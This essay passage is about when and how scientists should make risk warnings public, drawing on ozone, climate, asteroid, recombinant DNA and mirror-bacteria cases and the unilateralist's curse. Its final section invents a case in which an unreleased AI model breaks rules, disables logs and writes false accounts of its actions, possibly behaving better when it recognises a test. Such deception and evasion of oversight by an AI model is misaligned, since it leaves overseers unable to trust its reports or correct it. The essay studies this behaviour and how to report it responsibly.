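Scientists who go public often ask for a policy as well. In his book *The Honest Broker*, the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. distinguishes several roles they can take. An issue advocate tries to narrow the choice, often to one option. An honest broker sets out the options and their consequences. A science arbiter answers a decision-maker's factual questions. In the closing chapter, *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, Pielke (2007) calls advocacy a noble role in a democracy, but he objects to stealth advocacy, in which people present a political preference as if it followed from the science.

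By this test Rowland and Sagan did nothing improper, because both said openly what they wanted. The White House budget office came closer to stealth advocacy in 1989, when it tried to put its own position on climate policy into Hansen's testimony.

In a later summary of the book, Pielke says that committees make the best brokers because individuals rarely see every side of an issue. This is sound advice for the Academy, but it does little to help the person who has to speak first. The Academy's ozone panel met because two advocates had already held a press conference. *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?*, an essay from the Society for Social Studies of Science (4S), suggests a role that suits a lone scientist better, the "thoughtful partisan". The idea comes from the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who thought that all analysis serves some group's interests. A thoughtful partisan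 admits this but tries to help people solve the problem together instead of narrowing their choices.

Pielke also contrasts an approaching tornado with a national debate over abortion. An expert can tell people in a tornado's path to take shelter because they all want the same thing, whereas no measurement will settle the abortion debate because people want different things. A global catastrophe resembles the tornado in that nearly everyone wants to avoid it, but people disagree about the remedies, which burden some groups more than others. A scientist can therefore speak with authority about the danger of mirror bacteria but has no more say than any other citizen on whether to ban mirror ribosomes.

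### When precaution forbids everything

Supporters of early action often cite the precautionary principle, which has a mild version and a strong one. Under the mild version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments that face a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as an excuse to put off cost-effective measures. The strong version, in the 1998 Wingspread Declaration by scientists, officials and activists, calls for precautions even when cause and effect are not fully established. It also puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue the activity.

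The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that the strong version of the principle gives no guidance. Regulation, inaction and everything in between can all create risks to health or the environment, so a rule against creating risks forbids every option. People think the principle works because they look at only some of the risks. They notice losses more than missed benefits, trust nature more than new technology, and react to how bad an outcome would be while neglecting how likely it is.

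The American swine flu programme of 1976 fits his objection, because officials risked causing a nerve disease if they vaccinated 40 million people and risked a pandemic if they didn't. A ban on mirror ribosomes could likewise delay medicines. Some defenders of the principle reply that precaution should apply only above a fixed level of evidence, but this fails whenever the evidence that the precaution itself does harm also passes that level. The philosopher Martin Peterson has proved formal results against the principle. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* extends them to decisions in which nobody can assign probabilities, where supporters most wanted to use the principle.

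The Rio version survives Sunstein's objection because it only rules out a bad argument for delay. It would have supported a ban on CFC spray cans in 1974, when substitutes were cheap. It is less useful for more expensive measures, because people must first decide what counts as cost-effective, which requires some estimate of probability. The threshold F/(F + B) also avoids the objection, because it counts both the harm of acting and the harm of not acting.

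### Ideas that scientists avoid

Scientists may also never look at the evidence because they fear what colleagues would think. Huw Price, a philosopher who co-founded a centre at Cambridge for studying existential risk, calls this a reputation trap. In *Risk and Scientific Reputation* (2022), he describes how researchers avoid a disreputable idea because anyone who takes it seriously becomes disreputable too. The people already in the trap have evidence, but nobody respectable will read it. Price thinks this is dangerous when wrongly dismissing an idea would be catastrophic, and sums up his alternative as "High stakes/low bar". He wants scientists to stop using words such as "crank" and "pseudoscience", which attack a person's standing without answering the argument. His centre also deliberately used Cambridge's reputation to lend credibility to neglected risks.

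The cases partly support Price. Mercer's critics had more standing than he did, and researchers neglected the 1992 warning about mirror organisms for decades. When Relman and Szostak later warned about mirror bacteria, other scientists found the warning harder to ignore because Szostak was a Nobel laureate. Price hoped his centre would have the same effect. But reputation can also lead people to believe a mistaken warning, as reporters did with Marsden's asteroid warning because his centre was the world's clearing house for asteroid measurements.

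Price's own example, cold fusion, shows where the argument can go wrong. Cold fusion is the claim that nuclear reactions can release useful heat near room temperature, and most physicists rejected it after other laboratories failed to repeat a famous 1989 experiment. In 2015 Price was impressed by the Italian engineer Andrea Rossi, but Rossi's backers later refused to pay him, and his 2017 demonstration left Price unconvinced. By 2022 Price thought the claims of a Japanese company, Clean Planet, were at least 80% likely to be true. He had asked readers to consider how the company's published timeline of progress could exist if those claims were false.

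To go from 1% to 80% confidence in the claims, someone would need evidence about 400 times more likely if they were true than if they were false. A company's progress chart is much weaker evidence than that, because mistaken companies publish such charts too. Price also relied on thirty years of related experiments, but a Google-funded team that spent $10 million found no evidence of the original effect.

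High stakes justify investigating a less probable idea, but they don't make it more likely to be true. If a source of cheap energy would be worth $1 trillion, a $10 million test breaks even at a one in 100,000 chance of finding one. That would justify Google's spending on cold fusion, but not telling the public that it works. Scientists can likewise fund a test of a frightening idea long before anyone takes it to the public.

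### When any one of ten people can speak

So far the advice has been for one scientist. Often several people know the same thing, and any one of them can make it public. Suppose ten people each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding to disclose a dangerous finding. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

If each of 50 scientists has an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding to go public, the chance that at least one does so is 92%. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that this problem arises even if everyone is unselfish and their errors are as often too cautious as too bold. The group's average judgement may be good, but the person with the most favourable view of disclosure makes the decision. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two rabbits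 in Australia in 1859, which many others could have done but had not.

"The Unilateralist's Curse" proposes that people who could each act alone become less willing to do so, and describes several ways to put this into practice. The group can share its evidence, take a vote or leave the decision to an existing institution. Someone who cannot consult the others can imagine being the only one in favour of acting, and ask what that would suggest about their own judgement. The centres that tracked asteroid 2024 YR4 shared their evidence with one another before posting it, and the mirror-life group did the same for almost three years before going public.

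The philosophers admit that the rule has an awkward consequence. Most of Daniel Ellsberg's colleagues with access to the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, would presumably have voted against leaking them, so the rule would have counted against his decision to do so. An earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) suggests that the imagined vote might include outsiders affected by the decision. This matters in an AI company, where insiders may hold shares and outsiders bear much of the risk.

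Two forum posts raise further objections. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* uses game theory to argue that sensible people would allow for what others know instead of simply following their own impression. Real people do this only partly. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including AI researchers, in which people usually acted alone too often. But they also avoided being solely responsible for a bad result, which reduced the problem when only a few people could act and knew the stakes were high.

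The other post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, warns against counting opinions separately when they come from the same source. Suppose eight researchers each judge correctly four times out of five whether a danger is real, and the odds start out even. One thinks it is real and seven do not. If all eight judged independently, the odds are 4,096 to 1 that the danger is not real. If the seven are repeating their team leader's view, they count as one judgement, and the odds are even. A scientist who disagrees with everyone else should therefore find out how the others reached their view.

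The curse also has a mirror image. If ten people must all sign a joint warning, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly refusing, there is a 40% chance that no warning appears. Silence is likely even when one voice would be enough, because each person may wait for another to take the blame. Suppose speaking costs a person 30% of what that person gains from the warning. Someone who stays silent misses the gain only if all the others are silent too. If N people each stay silent with probability s, speaking and waiting are equally attractive when

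s^(N−1) = 0.3

Adding witnesses makes it more likely that all of them stay silent. The chance is 9% with two people and 26% with ten. Molina recalled that he and Rowland spoke up because nobody else was going to. Hubinger supported Coxon less than two hours after Coxon's thread, which suggests that some colleagues were more willing to speak second than first.

The same scientist can face both the unilateralist's curse and the problem of everyone waiting for someone else to speak. The curse is worst for details that nobody can take back once they are public, such as how to make a virus spread. Waiting is worst when many insiders know that a danger exists but none wants to be the first to announce it. It therefore makes sense to be slower to release such details than to disclose that the danger exists.

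### The cases side by side

The table applies the criteria to eight warnings. "Lead time lost" is the lead time that was lost, or would have been lost, by waiting for the evidence named in the cell.

| Case, and verdict in 2026 | Mechanism checked independently | Observed signal | Lock-in | Lead time lost by waiting | Cheap first remedy | Private routes tried | Danger in the warning itself | Warner's interests | Readiness to correct |
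| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ozone, 1974: real | Yes | No ozone loss yet | Strong | 11 years, for the ozone hole | Ban spray cans | Colleagues, then a journal | None | Reputation | High |
| Greenhouse, 1988: real | Yes | 0.4°C of warming | Strong | 7 years, for the IPCC to agree | Policies that pay for themselves | Officials, for decades | None | Research funding | Partial |
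| Nuclear winter, 1983: real mechanism, disputed size | Partly | None | Years of cold after a war | 8 weeks, for the journal | None | Closed review | Slight | Wanted disarmament | Partial |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974: false alarm | Not by enough infection specialists | None | Feared | A few weeks, to ask them | Short pause | Colleagues, then the Academy | Slight | Patent plans of two signatories | Relaxed the rules, never revised the letter |
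| Asteroid 1997 XF11, 1998: false alarm | No | Orbit measurements | None | A day out of 30 years | More observations | None | None | Wanted observations | A day late |
| Flu research, 2014: unresolved | Partly | Laboratory accidents | Total after an escape | Unknown | Pause a few experiments | Medical journal first | High if it includes methods | Favoured other research | Corrected an error in print |
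| Mirror bacteria, 2024: unresolved | On paper only | None | Total after a release | Almost 3 years, for private checks | Stop short of a mirror cell | Governments briefed | Low but growing | Some gave up their own projects | Invited refutation |
| AI, 2023–2026: unresolved | Incidents yes, extinction no | Attacks during tests | Feared | Possibly most of it | Incident reports | Inside the labs | Depends on the details | Shares, jobs, rival organisations | Untested |

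The first column separates the settled cases best. Other specialists had checked the chemistry of ozone and the physics of warming before anyone called for action. Marsden asked nobody outside his centre, and Berg's committee consulted too few people who knew how gut bacteria spread. The column on lead time is also useful. The missing check would have taken an afternoon for the asteroid and perhaps a few weeks for recombinant DNA, whereas proof of ozone loss or human-made warming took years. Before going public, a scientist can therefore ask which check is missing and how long it would take.

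A sound mechanism supports a claim that a danger exists, but not a forecast of when it will occur. NASA's chemistry was right in 1992, but the Arctic ozone hole it announced for that spring did not form.

Most of the other columns do not separate true warnings from false ones. Rowland and Molina were right although they had seen no ozone loss, while Marsden had measurements and was wrong. The biologists tried private routes first and asked for a modest remedy, but their fear still proved unfounded. Nearly everyone who gave a warning had some interest in being believed. These columns help with other decisions. A modest first remedy reduces the harm if the warning is wrong, and the danger of publicizing the warning determines how much detail to publish. Lock-in affects how long a scientist can safely wait. Readiness to correct limits the damage from a mistake, as Rowland showed in 1976.

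This is thin evidence, because only four of the eight verdicts are clear, two real dangers and two false alarms. A column of yes or no answers chosen by coin toss would match all four one time in 16, and with nine such columns, the chance that at least one would match is 44%. The better reason to trust the first column is that an independent check can find a mistake, whatever these four cases show.

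Famous cases are also a biased sample. The table includes no scientist who stayed silent and no worry that a telephone call resolved. The 2013 paper on the unilateralist's curse notes that people may remember lone dissenters who succeeded better than those who failed. Adding more false alarms to the table might make disclosing interests and correcting errors look more important. Britain's General Medical Council found in 2010 that Andrew Wakefield, who started the MMR vaccine scare, had failed to disclose funding linked to a planned lawsuit against vaccine makers, and he has never withdrawn his claim.

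Hindsight affects the entries too, since whoever fills in the table knows how each case ended. In 1983, a fair-minded person might have listed ozone as a false alarm and Rowland's correction as a retreat.

### An invented case: a model that hides what it did

Suppose Nadia, a safety researcher at a frontier lab in California, tests an unreleased model on 400 software tasks. It breaks a rule in 60 of them, for example by switching off a log. In 12 of those 60, it then writes a false account of what it did. The lab plans to start using the model for its own research in four weeks and to release it in twelve.

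She should first find out whether the model is deceiving people or just making mistakes. If the false accounts were ordinary errors, they should be about as common when the model has nothing to hide. She finds only two in the 340 runs where it broke no rule, a rate of 0.6%, compared with 20% after it broke one. Next she checks whether the instructions or the scoring rewarded false reports, and asks a colleague on another team to repeat the test without knowing what she found. A week should be enough for this. A clean repeat would not rule out deception, because the model may behave well when it recognises the test, but the repeat could still expose a fault in her own setup.

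She then has to decide whom to tell. Her manager and the head of safety can act fastest, so she should give them a dated written report with the logs attached. She should also ask others who have seen the logs to write down their views separately before discussing them, so that seven people don't repeat one opinion. The lab may bury the report, since a delay would cost it money. If the lab has admitted outside evaluators, she should ask it to give them the report at the same time, and treat a refusal as a reason to go to officials. California's SB 53 protects her if she reports to officials a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, because assessing such risks is her job. False reports in 14 of 400 runs, or 3.5%, may not meet that standard by themselves, so she needs to explain what the model could do if nobody could trust its reports.

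Nadia's deadline should be the start of internal use, in four weeks, because the model could do damage inside the lab long before any customer sees it. After the week of checking, she might give her managers another week to answer and then go to officials, who would have two weeks to act. Her managers could fairly object that one employee has no right to set a timetable for the company. She can partly answer this by using the lab's own published safety policy as the standard and asking an evaluator whether the timetable is reasonable. If the lab postpones internal use, she should wait longer.

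If the lab goes ahead and officials do nothing, she has a case for going public. She should get legal advice first, because SB 53 does not protect her if she talks to reporters and her figures are probably confidential. She may be able to say only that she reported repeated deception by an unreleased model, when and to whom she reported it, and that she does not know how often the deception would happen in ordinary use. She should state how many shares she holds and what result would change her mind. She should ask for an outside test before the lab uses the model further, not for a ban. If she also gives her own estimate of the chance of extinction, she should label it as personal and keep it separate from the test results.

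Such a statement may get little attention, whereas Coxon's fear reached 150 million people. But Nadia does not need an audience that large to get one model tested. A few legislators and a reporter who knows the subject could put enough pressure on the lab, and they would have a specific question to ask it.

She should withhold the prompts that reliably trigger the behaviour, any gaps she found in the lab's monitoring, and anything that would help someone steal or misuse the model. Withholding these details leaves the public unable to check her claim, and it suits a lab that wants to keep the matter quiet. Evaluators or officials who have seen the logs can confirm the finding without publishing the method. If the lab keeps evaluators out and officials won't comment, readers will have only her word. She should say so, and name the records an investigator should ask to see.
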